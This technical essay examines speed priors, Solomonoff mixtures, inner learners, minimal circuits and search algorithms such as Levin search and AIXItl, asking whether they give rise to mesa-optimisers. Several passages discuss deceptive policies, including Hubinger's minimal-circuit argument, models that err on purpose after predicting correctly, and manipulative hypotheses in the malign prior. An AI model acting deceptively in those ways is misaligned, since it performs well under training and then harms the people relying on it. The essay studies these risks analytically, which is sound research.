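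Speed priors charge for time gradually. The version in Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, is

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that compute x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes. This amounts to charging each program its length plus log2 of its running time. Schmidhuber's original version, S_Fast, comes from an algorithm that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of length up to i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps. Filan and colleagues show that S_Fast equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), up to a constant factor, so it charges twice for length and once for log2 of time.

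The following table gives the charges in bits after 1,000 tours, using the assumed program lengths and counting each check of a tour as one step.

| Program | Length | log2 of steps | Charge under S_Kt | Charge under S_Fast | Finishes within 10^12 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of tours | 55,800 | 16 | 55,816 | 111,616 | Yes |
| Brute-force search | 1,000 | 66 | 1,066 | 2,066 | No |
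| Dynamic programming | 1,300 | 39 | 1,339 | 2,639 | Yes |

The time penalty adds 56 bits to the brute-force program for the first tour and only ten more for the next 999 combined, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of running time. The stored list needs another 56 bits for every tour. The brute-force search still has the most weight of the three programs under both speed priors.

The comparison is closer when there is only one answer to store. Searching through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n checks, which adds n bits to the penalty under S_Kt, roughly cancelling the n bits saved by not storing the answer. Under S_Fast, stored bits count twice, so a search keeps an advantage of about n bits, minus twice the length of the searching program. S_Fast, which is Schmidhuber's prior, therefore favours short, slow programs more than S_Kt does.

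The same exchange of length for time appears in a result of Levin and Solomonoff that Achille and Soatto build on. If a specialised solver A is ℓ bits long, a universal solver can do the same task in at most 2^ℓ times A's running time. Leaving A out of a program therefore adds at most ℓ to log2 of the running time. Achille and Soatto prove a converse, that a system must learn at least k bits from past data to become 2^k times faster.

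Filan and colleagues prove two properties of S_Kt that justify calling it a speed prior. The strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. As a sequence gets longer, programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest program contribute a vanishing share. The second property doesn't affect brute-force search when every set has 20 points, because the search then takes a constant multiple of the time that dynamic programming takes. Its speed penalty stays about 27 bits larger, which is less than the 300 extra bits in the dynamic programming program. If each set had one more point than the last, the difference in penalty would grow without limit, reaching 146 bits at 50 points and passing 300 at a little over 80, after which dynamic programming would have more weight.

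Speed priors are computable but take a very long time to compute. Under Filan and colleagues' bounds, a good approximation takes exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt, and no such approximation of either runs in polynomial time. The proof of the last result resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. A polynomial-time approximation would predict every bit wrong on some sequence computable in polynomial time, but both priors make only a logarithmic number of errors on such sequences. In 10^18 steps, a computer gets through about 53 phases of Schmidhuber's algorithm. It completes only computations for which program length in bits plus log2 of running time is at most 53, so none of the programs in the table would run.

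Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that penalising length favours mesa-optimisers and that penalising time works against them, because a time penalty makes it worthwhile to work out heuristics in advance. The tour example fits the claim about length, but it suggests that the effect of a time penalty depends on how steep the penalty is and on whether there is a fast method that doesn't search. The running time of every known method for finding exact shortest tours grows enormously with the number of points.

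### Programs that search for programs

The compression argument still applies if R is a test for programs. A hypothesis can then contain a search over programs in at least three ways.

Suppose the stream to be predicted describes a series of tasks, chosen by a simple rule, and gives after each one the shortest program in some small language that performs it within a million steps. A short hypothesis can predict this stream by running all programs on each task in order of length and printing the first that succeeds within the limit. Without the limit, R might never finish testing some candidates. If no answer is longer than 30 bits, there are about two billion candidates per task, and testing them takes at most 2 × 10^15 steps, for a time charge of 51 bits. This hypothesis optimises, and it also constructs programs in the sense of the previous section, since a different task would lead it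 to print a different program.

Data like these are unusual. The nearest real equivalent is probably "code golf", in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on which programs dominate the mixture, mentions programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The lengths depend partly on the language. But these are only the shortest programs that people have found. An exhaustive search would predict the wrong program whenever the competitors had missed a shorter one, so a better hypothesis would need to represent how people write programs.

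A short predictive program could contain a search by simulating a world that contains programmers. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers several ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The whole universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth, because its initial state may be simpler. But the program must also specify where in the universe to find the typing, which could be very complicated, according to the essay.

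The essay estimates that a Game of Life world with intelligent inhabitants might take about 16 bytes to specify, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Half of the 16 bytes describe the starting pattern, which the essay supposes would fit in an eight-by-eight square of cells. The evidence for this is weak. The smallest pattern known to grow forever starts with ten cells, but growing forever is much simpler than developing intelligence. A program that produces intelligent inhabitants also does not by itself predict anyone's data.

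Like the simulated world in the previous section, such a hypothesis optimises only if its inhabitants' choices determine its output, as they do when the data are programs that the inhabitants write. Otherwise it only simulates optimisation. Separately, inhabitants who know about the predictor might try to influence its forecasts.

A logarithmic penalty on running time hardly discourages such simulations. If simulating the whole history took 10^120 steps, the penalty would be about 400 bits, far less than an exact description of a single room would take. A fixed limit on running time would exclude the simulation.

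The remaining way is for a program to write another program and run it. This came up in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, in an argument about models that predict correctly for a while and then err on purpose. Cohen argued that such a model has to compute the truth as a subroutine, and that the subroutine should be simpler than the whole model. The reply was that subroutines aren't always simpler, because a model might run one program, treat its output as a second program, and run that. The second program may be very long, for example if it simulates a human being in detail, even though the program that generates it is short.

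In symbols, if p is a program that prints x, then

K(x) ≤ K(p) + c,

because one can generate p from its shortest description and then run it. This saves bits only if p is compressible. If p is already the shortest program for x, then K(p) can't be smaller than |p| by more than a constant, since otherwise generating p and running it would give a shorter program for x. The reply is right that the shortest program can contain a subroutine longer than itself. But that doesn't show that the shortest program has aims of its own, because an honest model could use the same compression. The commenter agreed that this was the crux, and said that if an honest model always could, choosing the simplest model would be enough to avoid the problem.

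*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of an imaginary language called python^10, in which every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as a program. A program with 200 letters and digits would need 2,000 characters for them in python^10, or about 240 if the programmer wrote `exec` with each letter repeated ten times and put the ordinary program in quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly anything in python^10 is therefore to pass a program in another language to `exec`.

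A two-stage hypothesis contains a search over programs only if its first stage tests candidate programs and outputs one that meets a criterion. If the criterion is agreement with the data received so far, the hypothesis is also a learner. Running a generated program doesn't itself require any optimisation, since neither `exec` nor a routine that unpacks a compressed file compares candidate programs.

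### Minimal circuits

All of these hypotheses save length by using a lot of computation. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether selecting purely for low computation would exclude inner optimisers. He considers Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit handles inputs of a fixed size, and the number of gates measures how much computation it does. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimiser that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other aim.

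Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not pursue an aim of its own. Suppose a circuit predicts well because it works out each time that good predictions serve its aim. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed instruction to predict well would give a smaller circuit that can never decide to do otherwise. It is hard to prove that this replacement is always possible, because the reasoning about aims could be thoroughly mixed with the useful computation, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could separate them in every case. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without providing a practical way to find it. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts.

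Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a broader conjecture, which they call speculative, that no circuit of minimal size or minimal depth can be a mesa-optimiser. This is harder to believe. A circuit that finds the shortest tour for any 20 points, each with two 10-bit coordinates, must handle 2^400 possible maps. Storing the answers would take an impossibly large circuit, but dynamic programming, which compares routes, needs perhaps 10^11 gates. The smallest circuit can't be larger than that, and it may well compare routes too. Christiano's argument applies only to reasoning about whether to solve the problem, so it doesn't rule out these comparisons, which are part of solving it.

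Some problems also require a circuit to represent other agents. If the task is to predict the moves of an opponent who plans ahead, the smallest adequate circuit may have to contain the opponent's planning. Christiano replied that the question has to exclude problems that already have an agent's aims built into them, though nobody has precisely defined the problems that would remain.

In 2019 Hubinger argued that even a minimal circuit could be unsafe, on two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a given average performance works by learning, so that it searches for a good policy for the task in front of it and then runs that policy. The second is that, on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive, performing well in training and harmfully elsewhere. Now combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing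 one of them at random. The expected performance of any circuit on the large task is its average performance on the separate ones,

V_combined(π) = (1/|T|) · Σ V_T(π),

where π is the circuit, the sum runs over the tasks, and |T| is the number of them. The circuits that meet the required standard are the same as before, and so is the smallest of them. There is then a single task whose minimal circuit sometimes runs a deceptive policy. This can happen because the fastest way to find a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy.

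The derivation is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The derivation doesn't use any fact about deception, and it would apply equally to any other property that a circuit might have on one of the tasks. Most of the dispute has therefore been about the first assumption. Critics asked why the fastest solution would learn a policy when the right policy could be built in for each task. Defenders replied that this becomes impractical when there are many tasks, for example when the circuit must find the minimum of any convex function (one shaped like a bowl). A method that moves step by step towards the minimum would probably need much less computation than a table of answers. The critics accepted that a table would be too large, but still expected a set of good heuristics to need less computation than a general learning method. Nobody can settle this by looking at examples,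 because finding the smallest circuit is feasible only for very small problems.

Part of the disagreement came from treating small circuits and fast programs as the same. A program can quickly look up one entry in a huge table without reading the rest, so a prior that penalised only running time would favour tables. A circuit contains gates for the whole table, and all of them count towards its size. The argument for learning is therefore stronger for small circuits than for fast programs.

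One of the reviews posted under Christiano's question calls Hubinger's argument a promising framework for a negative answer, which is fair because the result depends on two unproved assumptions. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of these debates, repeats the hope that a steep penalty on computation time would "squeeze out" the extra computation that deception requires. It then rebuts this with Hubinger's argument that, with varied enough tasks and large enough models, both simplicity and speed favour models that learn. Even a prior that heavily penalises computation time might therefore give most of its weight to programs that contain a learning process, if the data are varied enough.

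## Hypotheses that are themselves learners

Some hypotheses learn from the data as it arrives. One example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias. After n tosses that include k heads, it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. A program that implements the rule takes only a few lines, but it adapts to a coin with any bias. Solomonoff induction, a far more general learning method, is also one of its own hypotheses.

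### The mixture inside the mixture

The hypotheses in the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x) are the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, so ξ is one of its own hypotheses only if it is also a lower-semicomputable semimeasure.

The mixture ξ is a semimeasure because every hypothesis satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), and multiplying both sides by w(ν) and summing over all ν preserves this inequality. It is lower-semicomputable because an algorithm can go through the list of hypotheses, keep improving its underestimates of ν(x) for those it has reached, and add them up with their weights. The total never falls and tends to ξ(x).

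The mixture therefore appears somewhere in its own list with a positive weight w. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight after data x is

w · ξ(x) / ξ(x) = w.

Sterkenburg describes the Solomonoff mixtures as aggregators for a pool that contains the mixtures themselves. His updating rule implies that data can never change the weight a mixture gives to its own copy, because the copy always gives the latest symbol the same probability as the mixture does.

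The copy also has no influence on the forecast. If we subtract w · ξ(x) from both sides of the definition of ξ(x), we see that the other hypotheses add up to (1 − w) · ξ(x), so they make the same forecasts without the copy.

The copy contains a copy too, with a weight of w² in the original mixture, and so on without end. This regress is harmless. Let ρ be the rest of the mixture, scaled up by 1/(1 − w) to replace the missing weight. Then ξ = (1 − w)ρ + wξ, and substituting the right-hand side into itself repeatedly gives

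ξ = (1 − w)ρ · (1 + w + w² + …) = ρ.

A machine that approximates ξ by running all programs in turn would eventually start running a program for the copy, which would later start running a copy of its own. Only finitely many levels would be running at any moment. The inner copies would be no easier to use than the outer mixture, because their forecasts are also only limit-computable.

The size of w depends on how many bits it takes to describe the mixture. If the description takes 200 bits, w is about 6 × 10^(−61).

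The pool also contains the Solomonoff mixtures for all other universal machines, and their weights do change. If one of them starts with a weight of 2^(−100) and its log loss on some data is 60 bits lower than the outer mixture's, its posterior weight is 2^(−40). With that starting weight, its log loss can never be more than 100 bits lower. The outer mixture is also a hypothesis in the other mixture's pool, so the log loss of each can exceed that of the other by only a limited amount. However, Sterkenburg reports that for any two of these mixtures there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

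### The same forecasts from different computations

Two programs that work differently can give every sequence of coin tosses the same probability. One counts the heads so far and applies Laplace's rule, printing heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. The other picks a bias between 0 and 1 uniformly at random when it starts, then tosses a coin with that bias forever. For three heads in a row, the first gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the second gives the average of p³ over all biases p, which is also 1/4. After three heads, the next toss is heads with probability 4/5 in both programs.

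Only the first program learns. The second doesn't use what it has printed, and its bias stays the same throughout. An observer who sees three heads learns something about that bias, so the second program's distribution looks like a learner's.

The same ambiguity affects the mixture's copy of itself. Sterkenburg writes the M of a universal machine as a weighted sum over all monotone machines. The weight of each machine depends on the length of the code that tells the universal machine to imitate it, which we can call an interpreter prefix. Let T be another universal machine, with a prefix of i bits. The programs that begin with this prefix contribute

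2^(−i) · M_T(x)

to the sum, where M_T is the Solomonoff mixture for T. Each of these programs consists of the prefix and one arbitrary program for T, and it runs that program and no other. It needn't enumerate anything or compare anything with the data. The outer updating does the learning by removing the continuations that contradict the data.

A single program can also list the programs for T, run them in turn, add up the weights of those that fit, and print symbols with the resulting probabilities. This program enumerates programs, but it computes the same distribution as the family of programs with the interpreter prefix, so the two are the same hypothesis if "hypothesis" means a distribution. The proof that the mixture contains itself is about distributions, so it doesn't show that an inner enumeration accounts for any appreciable part of the mixture.

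Suppose the enumerating program consists of the interpreter for T plus e bits for the enumeration and the sums. It gives the data the same probability as the family does, so its weight is always 2^(−e) of the family's. For e = 50, that is less than one part in 10^15. If T suits the data better than the outer machine does, both gain weight by the same factor, and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. Generating the interpreter from a compressed description might shorten the enumerating program, but the family could use the same description in its prefix.

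These calculations assume that hypotheses print data. Some versions of the theory, such as the one in Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025), instead use programs that read an input and output bits representing a probability. The program that picks a bias at random can't belong to such a pool, because it outputs coin tosses rather than a probability. To return 4/5 after three heads, a program has to calculate what three heads imply about the next toss, as Laplace's rule does. A pool of forecasting programs therefore needs explicit learners to make predictions that a pool of printing programs could make without them.

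### Is an inductor ever the shortest program?

Readers discussed inner learners in the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a post about whether goal-directed programs could manipulate Solomonoff induction. One commenter preferred to reason about a cut-off inductor with a uniform prior over all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit. This prior still favours short programs, because each one appears once for every way of filling the remaining space with unused bits. A 200-bit program therefore gets about 2^(−200) of the total weight.

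The commenter at first identified this inductor with AIXI-tl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on time and length. Another participant pointed out that AIXI-tl searches for proofs that justify its policies, and that the inductor is closer to Schmidhuber's speed prior.

A critic objected that a time limit would usually exclude our universe from the hypotheses, because simulating it takes so much computation. In the critic's view, a time-limited inductor works only because it searches a huge space of programs by brute force until it finds one that predicts well. That program could plausibly be a more efficient induction algorithm with its own sensible prior.

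The proposer replied that this would be fine, since the aim was only a computable predictor that works, but gave a reason to doubt it would happen. If an inductor P1 finds a program P2 and runs it, P1 is "pretty much never going to be the shortest implementation of P2". The critic didn't share this intuition, because even a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of inductor.

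Neither side gave figures, but an invented example shows that both statements can be true. Suppose the data consist of a block of 950 random bits that repeats forever. A direct program stores the block and prints it in a loop. The loop code takes 50 bits, so the program is 1,000 bits long. A learner has the block's length built in, but not its contents. It gives each of the first 950 symbols a probability of one half, records them, and then predicts that every later symbol will match the one 950 places earlier. Suppose the learner takes 200 bits, and a program that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss takes 20.

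A program's length plus its log loss determines its weight, and each additional bit halves the weight. The table gives this sum for each program. The last column gives minus log2 of the total weight of all the direct programs whose blocks still fit the data.

| Symbols seen | Coin-toss program | Learner | Direct program with the right block | All direct programs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
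| 0 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 300 | 320 | 500 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 950 | 970 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,020 | 1,150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After 300 symbols, the learner is 500 bits ahead of the correct direct program, because it is 800 bits shorter and has so far lost only 300 more bits in prediction. This fits the critic's remark about moderately complex worlds. But the learner is far from dominating the mixture. Nothing can reliably predict random bits, so the mixture has lost about 300 bits too, and the learner's share is about 2^(−500)/2^(−300) = 2^(−200). Because the mixture includes the coin-toss program, it has lost no more than 320 bits, so the learner's share is at most 2^(−180).

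The learner and the correct direct program are tied after 800 symbols. Once the learner has lost 950 bits, it is 150 bits behind, and the gap stays the same from then on. This fits the proposer's claim, since a learner plus everything it had to learn takes more bits than the finished program.

The last column shows why the learner's early lead matters so little. Each of the first 950 symbols halves the learner's weight, a loss of one bit, and eliminates half of the direct programs that still fit. The learner and the group therefore make the same forecasts throughout, and the learner's weight stays 150 bits below the group's. Those 150 bits are the assumed length of the code for reading the data and keeping a record. If that code had zero length, the learner and the group would have equal weight.

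In general, a learner whose program is s bits long has a posterior weight of

2^(−(s + its log loss − the mixture's log loss)).

The learner's share becomes noticeable only when its log loss is nearly s bits lower than the mixture's, and it can never be more than s bits lower. If the two losses are equal, the learner still has the tiny share it started with. This supports the proposer's claim for the ideal mixture, at least where the learner searches through programs that the mixture also contains separately.

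The claim requires a finished program P2 for the inductor to find, and some data have none. One example is a series of tosses of a coin whose bias is an incomputable number close to one half. Over a million tosses, Laplace's rule is expected to lose about ten bits more than someone who knew the exact bias. A program with a fixed bias that is wrong by 0.01 would lose about 290 bits more than that person, and its disadvantage would grow in proportion to the number of tosses. Laplace's rule eventually overtakes any program with a fixed bias, because no such program can have exactly the right one. But the program that picks its bias at random does as well as Laplace's rule, because it computes the same distribution.

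### Inner learners under a cut-off

The 2025 dispute was about a cut-off inductor, which limits the length and running time of its programs. Learners have so little weight in the ideal mixture mainly because of direct programs, and the limits exclude some of these, so the comparison can have a different result.

They also exclude the inductor itself. An inductor that admits programs of up to L bits and T steps may need about 2^(L+1) · T steps to run them all, far more than its own time limit. By a version of Putnam's argument, a faster program that made the same forecasts would not fit comfortably within the limits either. If it did, the pool would also contain a slightly longer program that always printed the symbol to which the inductor assigned the lower probability. The inductor would lose at least one bit on each of these symbols, but its total loss on the output of any program in the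 pool is at most about L bits.

Any learner in the pool must therefore differ from the inductor around it. It could be a smaller inductor of the same kind, but brute force doesn't achieve much within these limits. If T is 10^12 steps and testing one candidate program against the data takes 10^4, the inner inductor can test 10^8 candidates. That covers every program of up to 25 bits and about half of the 26-bit programs. In ordinary text, 26 bits is about three characters. Covering every program of up to 40 bits would take about 22,000 times as many steps, and each further bit would double that number.

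A useful inner learner must consider many possibilities without running through them one by one. Laplace's rule averages over infinitely many biases by keeping a count. Context-tree weighting, a more powerful data compression method from the 1990s, predicts each bit from the bits just before it, without knowing in advance how many of them matter or when. If up to ten previous bits may matter, there are about 10^181 possible patterns of dependence. The method averages over all of them exactly with eleven small updates per symbol, so it could process hundreds of millions of symbols in 10^12 steps. But it would predict the binary digits of π no better than chance, even though a short program can print them, because it only considers patterns of dependence on recent bits.

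The same difference in efficiency came up in a discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. One side argued that a manipulative hypothesis requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it, and said it would be very interesting if such a gap were possible. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem, including predicting the next bit, can be solved by algorithms that need very different amounts of computation. The commenter agreed that a manipulative hypothesis would have to run a more efficient algorithm than the inductor that contains it. The same condition applies to a learner without any aims. It isn't hard to meet, because a cut-off inductor runs every program in its pool to the end.

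An efficient learner can take over such an inductor's forecasts almost completely. If the limit in the example of the repeating block is 500 bits, every direct program is too long, but the learner and the coin-toss program are both short enough. The coin-toss program has more weight at first, but the learner loses none after the 950th symbol. Their weights are therefore equal at the 1,130th symbol, and by the 2,000th the learner has 2^870 times as much. If the pool contains no better learner, this one then makes practically all of the inductor's forecasts.

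According to *From SLT to AIT*, the usual error bound carries over to an inductor with a length limit when the shortest program that generated the data is within that limit. This stream does not meet that condition, because its block alone takes 950 bits. The inductor still predicts the stream well, because the comparison of log losses also applies to the learner. The inductor's total log loss is at most the learner's log loss of 950 bits plus about 200 bits for the learner's length.

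The length limit applies to a program as written, not to what it stores while it runs. After 950 symbols, the learner has the whole block in memory and behaves exactly like a 1,000-bit program that the inductor would not have admitted. A learner that can run for 10^12 steps has time to store many billions of bits. Learners in the pool can therefore acquire behaviour that no program in the pool could have had from the start.

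A time limit can favour learners in a similar way. If an exact simulation of the weather is too slow, a hypothesis has to use approximations. Suppose good approximations need 100 constants, each specified to 20 bits. Including them makes a program about 2,000 bits longer. A learner can instead estimate the constants from past weather, which adds running time and some log loss but very little length. If programs are limited to 500 bits, estimating the constants is the only option.

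The proposer and the critic disagreed about whether hypotheses of this kind are good enough. The proposer argued that most science outside particle physics consists of finding effective approximations. The critic replied that when we compare theories, such as evolution and its alternatives, we judge the theories themselves, without counting the approximations people use to work out their consequences. Both descriptions of science seem fair, but a cut-off inductor can separate a theory from its approximations as the critic wants only if one of its programs contains the theory and derives the approximations as needed.

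Once the direct programs are gone, the learners mostly compete with each other. The outer prior favours shorter learners by at most about L bits, and beyond that their weights depend on how well they predict. If the inductor finds a learner with a better prior than its own, it favours that learner only until the learner predicts worse than its rivals, whereas the critic expected the inductor to stick with it. In the example, if a new random block replaces the old one after 10,000 symbols, the 200-bit learner loses all its weight at the first mismatch, because it has been certain of every symbol since the 951st.

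Suppose that the pool also contains a 260-bit learner that gives each repeated symbol a probability of 99.9 per cent and starts afresh after a mismatch. By the 10,000th symbol, it has lost about 13 bits by reserving 0.1 per cent for a mismatch each time. Including its greater length, it is 73 bits behind the other learner and has about 10^(−22) of that learner's weight. One or two symbols later, it has practically all the weight because it lost only about ten bits on the mismatch.

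How quickly the inductor recovers from the change therefore depends on how its learners respond to unexpected data. The outer updating rule selects among the learners but does not affect how any of them learns.

### Agents that predict themselves

The copy of the mixture in its own pool is a hypothesis that the data arise as if drawn from the mixture. It does not include a predictor that receives the data. Wyeth similarly observes that Solomonoff induction does not expect to be running on a computer, and he came to think that this gives some support to worries about manipulation. An agent that acts has more reason to predict itself, because its behaviour affects what it will observe and other agents may be trying to predict that behaviour.

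AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among them. AIXI therefore lacks a "grain of truth" about such an environment, meaning a prior that gives positive probability to the policies of the other agents in it. As Leike explains, a Bayesian agent with such a prior learns to predict the other agents. This condition is realisability applied to a world with several agents, and it is difficult to meet. If we enlarge the set of hypotheses to include the agents, each agent has to reason about a larger set, which may make it too complex to belong to that set.

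Leike solves the problem with a reflective oracle, which answers whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above some threshold. These programs may themselves query the oracle. A program could query whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer about this program would be wrong, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the oracle's answers are consistent.

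Leike uses such an oracle to construct a large class of hypotheses that contains a grain of truth and is still limit-computable. Agents can use this class with Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior weight and acting for a while as though it were true. Leike shows that if agents do this in any unknown computable environment they share, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone.

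*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that describes an agent and its surroundings, including any other agents and how they learn. The agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. The set of hypotheses includes all computable universes and has the grain-of-truth property, so the agent's predictions converge to those of the universe it inhabits.

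A hypothesis that describes a universe containing the agent also specifies the agent's surroundings, so it can predict observations better than the mixture does. When it does, its weight rises. The mixture's copy of itself cannot gain weight because it has no information that the mixture lacks.

Including the agent also makes its own behaviour evidence about other agents. Suppose an agent's program takes 500 bits. Describing a universe with two identical agents requires that program plus a few bits to specify that it is used twice, whereas two unrelated agents of the same complexity require about 1,000 bits. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore strongly favours universes in which the agents resemble each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment,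 including other agents in it.

Predicting its own choices can change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under classical game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself. The self-predicting agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it expects a higher reward if it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that it is, because an agent that is part of the world has no reason to ignore what its choice implies about similar agents.

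These agents contain themselves in a stronger sense than the Solomonoff mixture does, but this doesn't show that a hypothesis runs a search for programs. A hypothesis that describes the agent can query the oracle for the result of the agent's reasoning and need not go through all the candidate universes itself. Real computers have no reflective oracle and can at best approximate a limit-computable one. A bounded agent trying to predict itself is in much the same position as the cut-off inductor, because it can't run a full copy of its own computation and still have time to act on the result. It has to use a model of itself that needs less computation and may be wrong about some of its choices.

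## How bounded inductors produce new hypotheses

A cut-off inductor runs every program within its limits. A real machine can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs some method for choosing which to test.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a general method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes these as inversion problems, where the task is to find a y such that g(y) = x, given a function g and a value x. Factoring a number is an example, since one can check two proposed factors quickly by multiplying them.

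Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time, and checks whatever comes out. It stops at the first correct answer. If p can find one, the search takes at most

2^(|p|) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 1,024, so the search ends after at most about a million steps (1,024 × 1,000), with other programs using 99.9 per cent of them.

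*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) explains how an ordinary computer can simulate the parallel version by working in rounds. In each round, every program p gets 2^(−|p|) · T steps, and T doubles if the round fails. The phases behind Schmidhuber's speed prior S_Fast are similar.

| Time limit T | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program | Steps for a 15-bit program |
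|---|---|---|---|
| 2^15 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |
| 2^19 | 16,384 | 512 | 16 |
| 2^20 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |

The 10-bit program fails at T = 2^19 and succeeds at T = 2^20. Since each round takes twice as long as the one before, the rounds take at most about 2.1 million steps in total.

Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. At a billion steps a second, it would take nearly two weeks to find a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, and about 4 × 10^16 years to find a 100-bit program that also needs 1,000 steps.

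For prediction, the check is whether a program reproduces the data so far. If checking time is negligible, the parallel version stops at the program with the lowest sum of length and log2 of running time. That program is the single best hypothesis under the speed prior S_Kt. Levin search is therefore an optimiser over programs in the 2019 sense, although it generates candidates blindly and uses the data only to test them. The program it returns may itself perform a search. Another program that fits the data equally well but predicts a different next symbol has no influence unless the search continues.

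### Searching through proofs

Levin search works badly when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it, as in Hutter's example of multiplying two large matrices. His own algorithm starts from a program p* that specifies the problem, however slowly it runs, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) emphasises that the algorithm searches the space of proofs rather than the space of programs.

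Three processes share the computer. One gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p computes the same function as p* within a time bound t_p, this process adds p and its bound to a list. Another 10 per cent goes to calculating the listed bounds for the input at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on. For any program p that the proofs cover, the total time is at most

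5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p don't depend on the input x.

The factor of 5 is small, but Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". His estimate of c_p doubles with each additional bit of proof length, so a 1,000-bit proof could require more than 10^300 steps. Schmidhuber considers both this algorithm and Levin search academic exercises, and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

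Hutter's algorithm could take a cut-off inductor as p* and look for a faster program that provably makes the same forecasts. The algorithm is an optimiser because it compares programs by their time bounds, and the program it selects might contain a search of its own. But that program is proven to give the same output as p* for every input, so an inner search could not change a forecast. Levin search does not guarantee this, because many programs that reproduce the past symbols predict different next ones.

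AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, uses proofs for a different purpose. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts from the idea of running every policy of up to l bits for up to t steps per cycle and taking the best action. Judging which action is best requires the expected reward under the full mixture, which no program can compute, so each policy outputs an estimate of its own future reward along with its action.

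A policy that always output an enormous estimate of its reward would always determine the agent's action. AIXItl therefore admits a policy only if a proof within a fixed length shows that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward. The agent first writes out every string of the permitted proof length and keeps the policies of at most l bits for which it finds such a proof. In each cycle, it runs these policies and takes the action with the highest estimate. This requires on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle, or about 10^15 for l = 30 and t = one million.

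According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the guarantee covers policies that meet the limits on length and time and have a short enough proof. The agent never uses a policy without such a proof, even an excellent one, and it can choose a worse policy over one that underestimates its own value.

A simpler design would keep AIXI's exhaustive planner and restrict only the mixture. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* rejects this design because, in chess, the agent would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force players with the same time limit t, which play very poorly.

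AIXItl is a base optimiser because it selects policies by their estimated reward, and some of the policies it selects may plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that analysing the selected programs might reveal other AI methods in them, though it calls this pure speculation. The proof requirement limits how high a policy's reward estimate can be, but not how the policy works.

### Reusing earlier programs

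These methods start from nothing on every new problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) instead works through a sequence of tasks and stores the programs that solve them. For each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on fresh ones. Later programs can't overwrite the stored code, but they can copy it, edit the copy and run it.

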